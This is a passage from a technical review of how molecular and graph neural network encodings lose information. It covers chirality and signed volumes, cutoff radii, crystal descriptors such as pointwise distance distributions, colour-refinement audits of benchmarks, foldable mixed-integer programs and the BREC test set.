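The best such a model can do is predict zero for every molecule.

Exact coordinates separate cis from trans, because some distances between atoms differ. They separate mirror images only if the model computes something that reflection changes. Distances and the angles between bonds stay the same. What does change is the sign of the volume spanned by three arrows $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ from the central atom to three of its neighbours, taken in a fixed order:

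$$V = (\mathbf{a} \times \mathbf{b}) \cdot \mathbf{c}.$$

For $\mathbf{a} = (1,0,0)$, $\mathbf{b} = (0,1,0)$ and $\mathbf{c} = (0,0,1)$, the signed volume is 1. Reflection changes $\mathbf{a}$ to $(-1,0,0)$ and the volume to $-1$, but all three lengths and all three angles stay the same. Torsion angles, which measure the twist along a chain of four atoms, also change sign. Some software deliberately removes quantities that change sign under reflection. Domina and Ceriotti (2026) note in *Using large language models to probe the limits of atom-centered structural descriptors* that descriptors invariant to reflection omit the components that would separate a chiral tetrahedron from its mirror image.

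### Experiments on chirality

Adams and colleagues tested whether four networks could learn to label a molecule R or S from its coordinates. They used 466,000 conformers (3D shapes that a molecule takes as its bonds rotate) of 78,000 enantiomers with one chiral centre each. They put all conformers with the same bond graph in the same training, validation or test set, so no network could memorise the answer for a test molecule. Guessing would score about 50%.

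| Network | Geometry it uses | Correct R/S labels |
|---|---|---|
| SchNet | distances | 54.5% |
| DimeNet++ | distances, angles | 65.7% |
| SphereNet | distances, angles, torsions | 98.2% |
| ChIRo, the authors' own | distances, angles, torsions combined for each bond | 98.5% |

DimeNet++ scored well above 50% although its output cannot change when a conformer is reflected. It would give the same answer for two exact mirror copies and be wrong about one of them, so the test conformers cannot all have been exact mirror copies. Differences in shape between separately generated conformers probably helped it tell some of them apart. In a related experiment, Adams and colleagues trained the networks to group conformers by molecule and then reflected the conformers. SchNet and DimeNet++ had appeared to separate the groups, but the groups merged after reflection. A score somewhat above chance is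 therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise mirror images.

The same team also predicted the direction in which 15,000 pairs of enantiomers rotate polarized light, a property that doesn't correlate with the R and S labels. ChIRo was right in 79.3% of cases, but only in 50.0% when it received neither coordinates nor stereochemical labels. An ordinary message-passing network with labels reached 74.4%, so labels can make up for much of the missing geometry. SphereNet reached only 65.5%, although its torsion angles contain the difference between enantiomers, so the shortfall must have come from the network or its training rather than the encoding.

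A network that passes a test on chiral centres may still fail on other forms of chirality. In *Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1,192 molecules with axial chirality, which often arises when two bulky groups cannot turn freely about the bond between them. When predicting which way each molecule rotates polarised light, DimeNet++ and ChIRo both scored 50.0%. Shi and colleagues' new network, ChiDeK, which receives a signed volume for each chiral unit, scored 69.2%. ChIRo probably failed because it is designed to ignore rotation about bonds, so that all conformers of a molecule look alike, but in many axially chiral molecules such a rotation turns one enantiomer into the other.

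Removing the signed input shows how much a model depends on it. When Shi and colleagues removed it from a simplified version of their network that predicted the signs of peaks in a spectrum, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 51.2%. Xie and colleagues' network had reached 77.8% on the direction of light rotation, but without the signed input it fell to chance on both outputs that change sign under reflection. Its predictions of the number and position of peaks, which enantiomers share, barely changed.

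Xie and colleagues also tested trained networks on 283 exact mirror pairs. ChiDeK changed its predicted direction of rotation for 79% of the pairs, and another network, ECDFormer, never did. One output of their own network gave opposite signs for all 283 pairs, as its form guarantees. In a separate check of their network on all 1,192 molecules, they reflected the coordinates and then reran the preprocessing. Otherwise, labels computed from the original coordinates could remain in the input and make a molecule and its mirror image look more or less different than they are.

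A model can keep reflection-invariant geometry if it receives the missing information in another form. *Monroe* (2026) describes a molecular network that uses only bond lengths and graph features, so two mirror-image molecules could have the same input, as could the two forms of a double bond. To distinguish them, its designers added edges that carry the stereochemical labels.

### The cutoff radius

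Networks that work on coordinates usually connect only atoms within a chosen distance of each other, so the input may leave out anything that depends on longer distances.

But-2-ene, a chain of four carbons with a double bond in the middle, shows the effect. This example leaves out the hydrogens and uses angles of 120° and bond lengths of 1.50, 1.34 and 1.50 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). In both the cis and the trans form, carbons two bonds apart are 2.46 Å from each other. Only the distance between the two end carbons differs, at 2.84 Å in cis and 3.85 Å in trans.

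| Cutoff | Distance between the end carbons in the input | Encodings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 Å | missing from both forms | identical |
| 3.0 Å | present only in cis | different |
| 4.0 Å | present in both, with different values | different |

Adding layers cannot fix the first case, because messages carry only the information in the edges. Nor can it help with two argon atoms that are 6 Å apart in one structure and 7 Å apart in another. With a cutoff of 5 Å, both structures become two unconnected nodes, so the network cannot learn how the energy changes between them.

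A cutoff can also produce two different graphs that message passing fails to tell apart. In *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions*, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2022) show two arrangements that message passing cannot distinguish when edges join only nearest neighbours, but can once second neighbours are included. They also construct pairs that distance-based networks confuse at every cutoff, but this failure comes from the network, since the two structures in each pair have different complete tables of distances.

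One can test whether the cutoff causes a collision by rebuilding the two graphs at increasing radii and noting where they first differ. A larger radius requires more computation because, in a dense material, doubling it gives each atom about eight times as many neighbours. Some programs limit this by keeping a fixed number of nearest neighbours, but the selection can be ambiguous when several are equally far away. In a simple cubic crystal, each atom has six neighbours at the shortest distance and twelve at the next. With a limit of twelve neighbours, the program has to pick six of those twelve, and the choice may depend on the order in which the file lists the atoms. *Material Property Prediction using Graphs based on Generically Complete Isometry Invariants* (2022) mentions this ambiguity in crystal graphs.

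### Crystals

A file describes a crystal by a unit cell (a block that repeats in every direction) and the positions of the atoms inside it. Infinitely many choices of cell and positions describe the same crystal. For example, one can double the cell and list every atom twice, move the cell's corner, or slant its sides. A network that reads cell lengths and positions directly may treat these descriptions as different materials.

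Always choosing the smallest cell does not solve the problem, because tiny movements of the atoms can change that cell's size. A row of atoms at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on has a smallest cell of length 1. If two of every three atoms move by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, to $1+\varepsilon$ and $2-\varepsilon$, the smallest cell's length becomes 3. *Recognition of near-duplicate periodic patterns by continuous metrics with approximation guarantees* (2022) warns that such perturbations can make a known crystal look new.

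Widdowson and Kurlin (2021), in *Pointwise Distance Distributions for detecting near-duplicates in large materials databases*, avoid the choice of cell altogether. Their pointwise distance distribution (PDD) takes three steps:

1. For each atom in the cell, list the distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the whole crystal, in increasing order.
2. Merge identical lists and give each remaining list a weight equal to the share of atoms that have it.
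3. Ignore the order of the lists.

*Accelerating Material Property Prediction using Generically Complete Isometry Invariants* (2024) works through a lutetium–silicon crystal with four atoms in its cell. With $k=2$, two atoms have the list (2.481, 2.481) and two have (2.881, 2.881), so the PDD is

$$\left(\begin{array}{c|cc} 0.5 & 2.481 & 2.481 \\ 0.5 & 2.881 & 2.881 \end{array}\right),$$

with the weights in the first column. Doubling the cell would produce eight lists instead of four, but merging them gives the same matrix.

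The PDD also changes gradually as atoms move. For the evenly spaced row of atoms, it is a single list, (1, 1). After the perturbation, it contains $(1+\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)$ with weight 1/3 and $(1-2\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)$ with weight 2/3. The largest differences between each list's entries and those of (1, 1) are $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ respectively, so the weighted average difference is $\tfrac{5}{3}\varepsilon$. Widdowson and Kurlin prove that moving every atom by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the PDD by at most $2\varepsilon$ under this measure.

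They also prove that the PDD, together with the lattice (the set of shifts that repeat the crystal) and the number of atoms in the cell, determines almost every periodic arrangement up to reflection. The exceptions have certain coincidences among their distances. Symmetrical crystals often have these coincidences, so the evidence for real crystals is partly empirical. *Inorganic synthesis-structure maps in zeolites with machine learning and crystallographic distances* (2023) reports that the PDD distinguished all of the more than 670,000 periodic crystals in the Cambridge Structural Database, in over 200 billion comparisons. The PDD still cannot distinguish left-handed from right-handed quartz, which are mirror images, and its basic form does not record which chemical elements the atoms are.

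Other crystal encodings merge many more structures. *LeMat-Bulk* (Siron, Djafar and colleagues, 2025) joins bonded atoms into a graph, runs colour refinement on it and combines the resulting code with the chemical formula and the symmetry group. Straining the crystal lattice by 50% usually left the code unchanged, because the bonds still joined the same atoms. This helps to recognise the same material in two databases that list slightly different geometries. But a network that predicted energy from such a graph alone would give the same prediction for structures with very different energies. Equal codes also do not prove that the bond graphs are the same, because colour refinement cannot distinguish some pairs of different graphs.

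Symmetry labels can group different structures together and separate similar ones. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems for a new compound, GdNiSn<sub>4</sub>. Zhang and colleagues compared it with known crystals using a variant of the PDD that subtracts the normal growth of distances with $k$. Two known crystals had the same symmetry group as the new compound and the same sequence of symmetry positions for their atoms, but were 0.75 and 1.02 Å away by this measure. The closest match, a database entry for LuNiSn<sub>4</sub>, was only 0.036 Å away but had a different symmetry group. When Zhang and colleagues measured LuNiSn<sub>4</sub> themselves, they found that it had the same structure type as the new compound and that the earlier assignment was wrong.

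### Duplicates in crystal databases

Duplicate entries matter because the same crystal may end up in both the training and the test set, where a model can score well by memorizing it. Widdowson and Kurlin used PDDs to compare nearly two million crystals from five large databases within two hours on a desktop computer, and found thousands of previously unknown near-duplicates. Siron and colleagues used their graph code to find about 4,700 duplicates within the Materials Project, a database of calculated materials, and 50,580 entries it shares with Alexandria, another database.

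The method has also cast doubt on claims that certain crystals are new. Anosova (2026) reports in lecture slides that every crystal presented as new by A-lab, an automated laboratory, had a near-duplicate in a database of known inorganic crystals. But crystals with nearly the same geometry can be different materials. The closest matches to GdNiSn<sub>4</sub> had the same arrangement with another element in place of gadolinium, so one has to compare the elements separately.

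Two crystals can also share a code without being exact copies. Siron and colleagues examined 150 pairs with the same code that another model had rated as most dissimilar. Their densities differed by 1.71 g/cm³ on average, but by only 0.10 g/cm³ after a quantum-mechanical calculation moved the atoms to lower-energy positions. Most of these pairs were probably the same material at different stages of calculation. Such pairs are duplicates in a catalogue but distinct inputs for a model that predicts the energy of a given geometry.

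Siron and colleagues also report that the PDD often failed to match a crystal with a shifted copy of itself. Shifting a whole crystal changes none of its distances, so this result contradicts the proof by Widdowson and Kurlin. The cause must be the software or how the test shifted the atoms. Before trusting any comparison tool, one should check that it returns zero for two descriptions of the same crystal.

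### The round-trip test

One can look for all of these losses by trying to recover the object from its encoding:

1. Decide which objects count as the same. Rotating or renumbering a molecule never matters for a property such as energy. Whether reflection or a change of conformer matters depends on the property.
2. Encode an object and save exactly what the network receives, after all preprocessing. Set the original file aside.
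3. Reconstruct every object that fits the saved data. For a bond graph, list all its stereoisomers. For a graph with distances, search for other positions of the atoms that give the same edges and lengths, and include the mirror image.
4. Compare each reconstruction with the original, using coordinates and signed volumes. Encode those that differ again, and confirm that the result matches the saved data. This comparison has to allow for renumbering, and it needs an exact isomorphism test, because colour refinement would add its own collisions.
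5. List the pairs that merge, with the property values of both members, and set aside those with equal values.
6. Test the opposite error by renumbering and rotating the original or choosing another unit cell. Encode it again, and list any case in which the encoding changes by more than a renumbering.

The table gives the result for cis- and trans-but-2-ene and for the two mirror images of butan-2-ol, an alcohol with one chiral centre. Hydrogens are left out, and the two butan-2-ol molecules have exactly mirrored shapes.

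| Encoding | But-2-ene, cis and trans | Butan-2-ol, mirror images |
|---|---|---|
| Elements and bonds | merge | merge |
| Elements, bonds and stereochemical labels | separate | separate |
| Elements and distances up to 2.7 Å | merge | merge |
| Elements and all distances | separate | merge |
| Elements, all distances and signed volumes | separate | separate |

The last two encodings can also make the opposite error and give one molecule many different inputs. In butan-2-ol, for example, rotation about the middle bond changes some of the distances between atoms. To predict a property of the molecule as a whole, the model then has to learn to make the same prediction for all of these inputs, or average its predictions over several conformers.

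Full reconstruction is often impractical for large structures. An easier test is to change an object deliberately, such as by reflecting it, exchanging cis for trans, stretching the cell or moving a distant fragment, and check whether the encoding changes. Siron and colleagues tested their code this way by adding increasing amounts of random noise to 100 materials. This test finds only the kinds of collision that someone thought to try. Measuring how often they occur in a particular labelled dataset requires a separate count.

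## Searching a dataset for indistinguishable graphs

Message passing may still merge some graphs even when the encoding keeps everything that matters. A merged pair such as decalin and bicyclopentyl causes errors only if the dataset contains both and they have different labels. One can count these cases without training a network, by running colour refinement on the whole dataset. The count gives the best score that any message-passing network could reach on those graphs.

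### Grouping the graphs

The audit has five steps:

1. Put every graph in the form that the network receives, with the same node and edge features.
2. Find isomorphic copies and keep one graph from each set of copies. Save the labels of the others for step 5.
3. Run colour refinement on all the remaining graphs with the same HASH, for as many rounds as the network has layers.
4. Group the graphs that have the same number of nodes of each colour. Any group with more than one graph is a collision.
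5. Return the copies to their groups and compare the labels within each group. A group limits the network's score only if its labels differ.

A program can avoid comparing every pair of graphs by turning each graph's colour counts into a key and sorting the graphs by key. This saves a lot of work on a dataset such as ZINC, whose collection of about 250,000 drug-like molecules has some 31 billion pairs. Isomorphic graphs always have the same key, so only graphs whose keys match need the slower exact test for isomorphism in step 2. Some programs shorten the colours to fixed-length codes, and two different colours may then receive the same code by chance, so any unexpected group of graphs with matching keys should be checked again.

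### The accuracy ceiling and the error floor

A message-passing network must give one answer to all the graphs in a group. If group $c$ contains $n_{c,y}$ graphs with label $y$, answering $y$ gets $n_{c,y}$ of them right, so the best answer is the most common label. The network can choose its answer for each group independently, so the accuracy ceiling for $N$ graphs is

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \max_y n_{c,y}.$$

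For numerical targets, suppose that the network predicts $a$ for a group of $n_c$ graphs with values $y_i$ and mean $\bar y_c$. The squared errors add up to

$$\sum_{i \in c}(y_i - a)^2 = \sum_{i \in c}(y_i - \bar y_c)^2 + n_c(\bar y_c - a)^2.$$

The last term disappears when $a$ equals the group mean, and no prediction can reduce the other. The lowest possible mean squared error, or error floor, is therefore

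$$\text{floor} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i \in c}(y_i - \bar y_c)^2.$$

If the score is the mean absolute error instead, the best prediction is the group's median.

The table shows a small example with invented values. Molecules with a value above 5 count as active, and the network receives only the carbon skeletons.

| Molecule | Value | Class | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *trans*-Decalin | 8 | active | A |
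| *cis*-Decalin | 6 | active | A |
| Bicyclopentyl | 1 | inactive | A |
| Cyclohexane | 7 | active | B |
| Hexane | 3 | inactive | C |
| 2-Methylpentane | 4 | inactive | D |

The best prediction for group A is "active", which is right for two of its three molecules. The other groups have one molecule each, so the highest possible accuracy is 5/6, or about 83%. For the numerical values, the best prediction for group A is its mean, 5. The squared errors are 9, 1 and 16, which total 26, so the lowest possible mean squared error is 26/6, or about 4.3.

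Message passing causes only part of this error. The two forms of decalin have the same skeleton, so even a model that separated all non-isomorphic graphs would have to give them the same prediction. The best such prediction is 7, which gives a squared error of 1 for each form. The encoding therefore accounts for 2 of the total squared error of 26, and the architecture for the other 24. In classification, the architecture accounts for all of the lost accuracy, because both forms of decalin are active and a model that separated them from bicyclopentyl could reach 100%.

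It is therefore useful to calculate the ceiling or floor twice, first with graphs grouped by colour counts and then with only isomorphic graphs grouped together. A more expressive network can remove the difference between the two results, but improving on the second would require changing the input or the labels.

### Audits of standard benchmarks

*A Survey on Graph Kernels* (2019) reports an early audit of this kind. Graph kernels classify graphs by calculating how similar they are, and one widely used kernel compares the colour counts from colour refinement. The survey measured the share of graphs in each dataset that a kernel could distinguish from all others, and the share it could distinguish from all graphs with a different label. The second measure is stricter than the accuracy ceiling. In the example above, only three of the six molecules would pass, because every molecule in group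 A shares its colour counts with a molecule of another class. A model can still classify five of the six correctly.

Zopf later carried out an audit for message-passing networks on 11 datasets that other researchers had used to test more expressive networks. The table gives results for six of them, with node labels as the initial colours where a dataset has them. A graph counts as identified if no non-isomorphic graph in the dataset has the same colour counts.

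| Dataset | Graphs | Without an isomorphic copy | Identified after 1 round | Identified after 3 rounds | Ceiling after 1 round | Ceiling after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 87% | 32.32% | 96.34% | 95.74% | 100% |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 97% | 94.18% | 100% | 99.54% | 99.83% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 99.73% | 99.73% |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 78% | 100% | 100% | 97.98% | 97.98% |
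| IMDB-B | 1,000 | 42% | 100% | 100% | 88.60% | 88.60% |
| IMDB-M | 1,500 | 19% | 100% | 100% | 63.27% | 63.27% |

MUTAG contains molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. One round identifies only 53 of its 164 non-isomorphic graphs (32.32%). Yet the accuracy ceiling is 95.74% (180 of all 188 molecules), because most of the molecules that share colour counts also share a label. After three rounds, six graphs still share their colour counts with another, but the labels agree within every group, so the ceiling is 100%.

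Each graph in IMDB-M shows the actors who have appeared in films with a particular actor, with edges between those who have appeared together. Its label is one of three film genres. One round distinguishes all the non-isomorphic graphs, but accuracy can't exceed 63.27%, so any network must misclassify at least 551 of the 1,500 graphs. This is because many graphs are exact copies of one another with different labels. For example, if all the actors in a graph come from a single film with a cast of twelve, every actor is joined to every other, whether the film is a comedy or a romance.

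Even a model that solved the graph isomorphism problem perfectly would have the same ceiling, because it must give identical graphs the same answer, so the ceiling isn't caused by a lack of expressiveness. Zopf also described each graph by counts of small subgraphs, which can reveal structures that colour refinement misses, and the ceiling was again 63.27%. The kernel survey had already reported the conflicting copies and concluded that the data don't contain enough information for perfect classification. Raising the ceiling would require additional input, such as who the actors are.

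Conflicting copies also explain why the ceiling for NCI1 stays at 99.83% even though three rounds distinguish all non-isomorphic graphs. The conflicts affect about seven of its 4,110 molecules. NCI1 graphs record atom types but not bond types, so some of these "copies" may be different molecules with the same graph. Comparing the original molecules can test this before the conflicts are treated as label errors.

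A high ceiling does not show that a network can learn the task. Zopf also calculated ceilings for zero rounds without node labels, where graphs are distinguished only by their number of nodes. On MUTAG, the node count uniquely identifies less than 1% of the graphs, but the ceiling is still 86.17%. Much of that comes from the groups being small. A graph alone in its group always counts as correct, and in a group of two with class labels decided by coin tosses, the most common label is right 75% of the time on average. Shuffling the class labels across the dataset and recalculating the ceiling shows how high it would be by chance.

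*Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023) uses adjusted mutual information, which measures how much one grouping of the graphs reveals about another, beyond what chance would produce. The groups from three rounds of colour refinement sometimes matched the labels better than the groups of isomorphic graphs did, because graphs with different structures often have the same label. Separating more graphs can therefore lower this score, even though it can never lower the ceiling.

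*What Expressivity Theory Misses* (Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2025) also ignores isomorphic copies and reports the share of graphs that colour refinement identifies. This share is over 99.99% for the full ZINC collection and 100% for six other datasets, including a smaller selection from ZINC and a set of peptides. Fewer than about 25 molecules in the full collection can therefore be involved in collisions. Even if their target values differed as much as possible, these collisions alone would cause a root-mean-square error of less than 0.5% of the range of the targets.

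Kemper and colleagues also report 100% for MUTAG, where Zopf found 96.34% after three rounds. They may have used more rounds or included bond types, but they do not give the number of rounds alongside their results. Reporting the number of rounds and all the starting features makes audits easier to compare.

### Nodes that share a colour

Some networks make a prediction for every node, so an audit must also look for collisions between nodes in the same graph. Optimisation problems such as mixed-integer programs provide many examples. A mixed-integer program minimises a linear cost subject to linear constraints, where some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. To give the program to a network, one builds a graph with a node for each variable and each constraint. An edge joins a variable to every constraint that contains it, with the variable's coefficient as the edge feature.

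Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks*, call a program foldable if at least two of its variables, or two of its constraints, still have the same colour when colour refinement stops. They give a pair of foldable programs that correspond to the hexagon and the two triangles. Each node stands for a variable that can be 0 or 1, and each edge for a constraint that the two variables at its ends must add up to 1. In the hexagon, the values can alternate between 0 and 1. In a triangle, adding the three constraints gives

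$$2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) = 3,$$

which is impossible for whole numbers. One program therefore has a solution and the other does not, but every message-passing network gives the same answer for both.

Programs that are not foldable avoid this problem. If every node has its own colour, two programs with the same colour counts must be isomorphic, because their nodes can be matched by colour. Chen, Liu and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of such programs, some message-passing network correctly predicts which of them have a solution. They also trained networks on 1,000 programs of each kind. Large enough networks made no errors on the non-foldable programs, but no size they tried was enough for the foldable ones.

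Real programs often contain identical machines, vehicles or boxes, and many of their coefficients are 1, which makes foldable programs more likely. If all coefficients were arbitrary real numbers, foldable programs would be rare because exact coincidences would be unlikely. *Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks for (Mixed-Integer) Quadratic Programs* (2024) states a result of this kind for programs whose costs may also contain squares and products of variables.

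Foldable programs are common in MIPLIB 2017, a widely used collection of mixed-integer programs. Chen, Liu and colleagues found fewer than half as many colours as nodes in about a quarter of its problems, so over half the nodes in each of those problems share a colour with another node. A quarter is only a lower bound on the share of foldable programs, because a single shared colour is enough to make a program foldable. *When GNNs meet symmetry in ILPs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 32% of the problems in MIPLIB have symmetries. Symmetric variables can be exchanged without changing the program, so they always have the same colour, and at least about 32% of the collection should therefore be foldable.

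Some foldable programs are not hard to distinguish from others. *Rethinking the Capacity of Graph Neural Networks for Branching Strategy* (2024) uses a weaker condition than being unfoldable. It allows shared colours as long as all variables of one colour have the same coefficient in all constraints of any given colour. A program with the single constraint $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1$ and equal costs meets this condition, although its two variables share a colour. The hexagon program does not, because each constraint contains only two of the six variables. Colour refinement is enough to check the condition, and how often it holds depends heavily on the dataset.

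A network can still have trouble with a program that meets this condition if it has to predict the solution itself. Bin packing, for example, means fitting items into as few equal boxes as possible. Chen, Li and colleagues generated problems with 20 items and 420 variables, most of which record whether a particular item goes into a given box. The boxes are interchangeable, as are items of the same size, so the variables fall into only 14 sets of symmetric variables on average. A network can therefore produce at most about 14 different values for the 420 variables, and it has to give an item the same value for every box.

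For these programs, the audit should check whether any correct solution gives the same value to all variables of the same colour. The majority vote would give the wrong ceiling, because a program may have several equally good solutions. For example, if two variables must add up to 1, both (0, 1) and (1, 0) are correct, but a network that gives the two variables equal values can produce neither.

Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, ran such an audit on logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. The graph has a node for each clause, each variable and each variable's negation. For each formula, they ran colour refinement, required nodes of the same colour to have the same truth value, and passed the constrained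 formula to an ordinary solver. If the solver found no solution, no message-passing network with as many layers as there were refinement rounds could predict a solution to the formula.

Nearly all randomly generated formulas passed, usually after three or four rounds. When every clause in a formula has three entries, the first round shows how many clauses contain each variable or its negation. The second round adds nothing because all the clauses still look alike. Only the third gives information about the other entries in the same clauses, so a two-layer network would often fail where a three-layer network could succeed.

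The results were much worse for 448 solvable formulas from international solver competitions, which include problems from cryptography, scheduling and hardware design. Only 234 still had a solution after Peltonen and Wattenhofer added the requirement. Formulas from 38 of the 69 problem families failed, including all 11 about multiplier circuits and 23 of the 42 from cryptography. The cryptographic formulas that passed needed almost 16 rounds on average, far more than the random formulas.

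### Graphs outside the dataset

A developer who audited only the random formulas would have found almost no problems and might then have used the network on industrial formulas. An audit covers only the graphs it includes. Zopf defines an identified graph relative to the dataset, so adding one molecule can create a collision with a molecule that was previously identified.

*One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output* (2026) shows that this can happen with small molecules too. Colour refinement gave different colour counts to all 232,191 molecules in a set taken from MOSES, a standard collection for testing programs that design new molecules. But a complete search of molecular graphs with up to seven atoms found six pairs that colour refinement could not separate. A network that passed the audit on the MOSES set could therefore still fail on molecules much smaller than typical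 drugs. This matters especially when a program proposes new structures and uses the network to rank them.

One can check a graph against all possible graphs, not just those in a dataset. A graph is amenable if colour refinement distinguishes it from every graph that is not isomorphic to it. *Graph Isomorphism, Color Refinement, and Compactness* (2015) gives a test for amenability that takes time growing only slightly faster than the size of the graph. All graphs with up to four nodes and all forests (graphs without cycles) are amenable, according to *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*.

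A graph that is not amenable has at least one twin with the same colour counts. One can look for a twin by rearranging edges so that every node keeps the same number of neighbours of each colour. *Breaking the Symmetries of Amenable Graphs* (2025) describes a simple case, in which all nodes of one colour have the same number of neighbours among themselves and one can replace the edges between them with another regular pattern. For example, this turns the hexagon into two triangles.

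Decalin becomes bicyclopentyl in a similar way. In decalin, two bonds join the four carbons furthest from the branching carbons in pairs, each linking a carbon nearer one branching carbon to a carbon nearer the other. Breaking both bonds and joining the two carbons nearer each branching carbon instead puts each branching carbon in its own five-membered ring. Every atom still has the same number of neighbours of each colour.

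The network may never receive a graph's twin. The carbon skeleton of cyclohexane is a hexagon, so it is not amenable, but its only twin is a pair of triangles, which would be two separate cyclopropane molecules. If all the inputs are single connected molecules, the network never has to tell the two apart. The amenability test can therefore flag graphs that cause no problem in practice, but a dataset audit alone can miss real collisions. Using both narrows the search to graphs that are not amenable and have twins the network might receive.

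Both tests miss losses that occur in a particular network but not in colour refinement. *One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output* studies quantum circuits that encode molecules, one of which merged 10,092 recorded pairs. Colour refinement separated 86% of these pairs after one round and all of them within three, so an audit based on it would have missed them all.

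## Testing a network on pairs of graphs chosen to be hard

Running a network on two different graphs and comparing the outputs reveals losses of expressiveness that occur only in that particular network. For some newer architectures this is the only option, because nobody has worked out how they compare with the $k$-WL tests. The number of pairs that a network separates in a fixed set of hard pairs is a score for its realised expressiveness. The score depends on the pairs chosen and on the rule for deciding that two outputs differ.

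### Why older test sets gave all-or-nothing scores

Before 2024, researchers mostly used three sets of graphs called EXP, CSL and SR25. Wang and Zhang (2024) point out in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* that these sets contain few graphs that really differ, and that the graphs within each set are about equally hard to separate. The last row of the table describes BREC, the larger set they built as a replacement.

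| Set | Graphs | Essentially different graphs | Nodes per graph | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP | 1,200 | 6 | 33–73 | close to 100% |
| CSL | 150 | 10 | 41 | close to 100% |
| SR25 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 6.67% or 100% |
| BREC | 800 | 800 | 10–198 | 20% to 70% in 2024 |

The graphs in EXP come in pairs, and each graph has two separate parts. One is a core that colour refinement cannot distinguish from the other graph's core. The other part is identical in both graphs and only adds noise. The network has to sort the graphs into two classes. The 600 pairs contain only three different pairs of cores, so a network that tells apart the two cores in each of those three can classify nearly all the graphs correctly.

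CSL stands for circulant skip links. Each graph is a ring of 41 nodes with extra edges that skip a fixed number of nodes, so every node has four neighbours. Ten skip lengths give ten different graphs, and the set contains 15 copies of each with the nodes renumbered. The network has to identify which of the ten graphs each copy is.

SR25 consists of 15 strongly regular graphs. In each one, every node has 12 neighbours, any two joined nodes have 5 neighbours in common, and any two unjoined nodes have 6. Because these numbers are the same in all the graphs, 3-WL separates none of them. (In Wang and Zhang's numbering, 3-WL is as strong as the folklore version for pairs of nodes.) A network that gives every graph the same output identifies one in 15 correctly, or 6.67%. Most networks score exactly that, but some that partly exceed 3-WL score 100%.

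Networks that score almost the same on one set of graph pairs can score very differently on another. Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, compared two ways of training a network that receives random numbers as node features. Both versions scored almost 100% on EXP. On BREC, one separated 161 of the 400 pairs and the other 226.

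### The four families of BREC

BREC is named after its four families of graph pairs: Basic, Regular, Extension and CFI. Colour refinement separates none of the 400 pairs. All nodes have the same features, so a network can tell the graphs apart only by their structure.

The 60 Basic pairs test whether a network can do anything that ordinary message passing cannot. Wang and Zhang ran colour refinement on all 11.7 million graphs with ten nodes and found 83,074 that gave the same result as at least one other graph. They excluded regular graphs and drew the pairs at random from the rest.

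The 140 Regular pairs cover several levels of difficulty. Fifty are ordinary regular graphs with six to ten nodes, which 3-WL can separate. It cannot separate any of the other 90:

- Fifty pairs are strongly regular graphs with 16 to 35 nodes, including the 4×4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph.
- Twenty pairs satisfy the "4-vertex condition". They are strongly regular, and the number of edges among the common neighbours of two nodes also depends only on whether those two nodes are joined.
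- Twenty pairs are distance-regular, which extends the conditions on common neighbours to nodes that are further apart.

A network that separates more than 50 Regular pairs must therefore detect something that 3-WL misses.

The 100 Extension pairs can be separated by 3-WL but not by colour refinement. They build on Papp and Wattenhofer's comparison of ways to extend message passing, and most are pairs of ten-node graphs that some simple extension fails to separate. Message passing separates only 5 of the 100 pairs when each node receives counts of the connected subgraphs of up to three nodes around it, and 84 when the counts cover subgraphs of up to four nodes.

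The 100 CFI pairs use the Cai–Fürer–Immerman construction on base graphs with three to seven nodes. According to *FloydNet* (2026), 3-WL separates 60 of them, 4-WL separates another 20, and neither separates the last 20. These graphs have up to 198 nodes, so they also test whether a network can combine information from distant parts of a graph. When Wang and Zhang gave each node an exact code for everything within two edges of it, the codes separated 298 of the 300 pairs in the other families but no CFI pair. With a radius of ten edges, they separated all 400 pairs.

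### How the test decides that two outputs differ

In exact arithmetic, a network that ignores node numbering would give the same output for every renumbered copy of a graph, and any difference between two graphs would be real. But computers round after each addition, and renumbering changes the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Wang and Zhang therefore measure how much the outputs vary when only the numbering changes. Their test treats each pair of graphs $G$ and $H$ separately:

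1. Train a new network $f$ on these two graphs alone. The loss is the cosine of the angle between their output vectors, or zero if the cosine is negative:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; \frac{f(G)\cdot f(H)}{\lVert f(G)\rVert\,\lVert f(H)\rVert}\right).$$

2. Make $q = 32$ copies of each graph, numbering the nodes at random each time.
3. Run the trained network on all the copies and take the differences $\mathbf{d}_i = f(G_i) - f(H_i)$. Each difference is a list of $d = 16$ numbers, because the network has 16 outputs.
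4. Calculate the mean difference $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$ and the covariance matrix $S$, which records how much the differences scatter around their mean. Combine them into Hotelling's statistic,

$$T^2 = q\,\bar{\mathbf{d}}^{\top} S^{-1}\,\bar{\mathbf{d}}.$$

5. Compare $T^2$ with the threshold below.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with $G$ and a renumbered copy of $G$ in place of $H$. The pair counts as separated only if $T^2$ is above the threshold for the two different graphs and below it for the two copies of the same graph.

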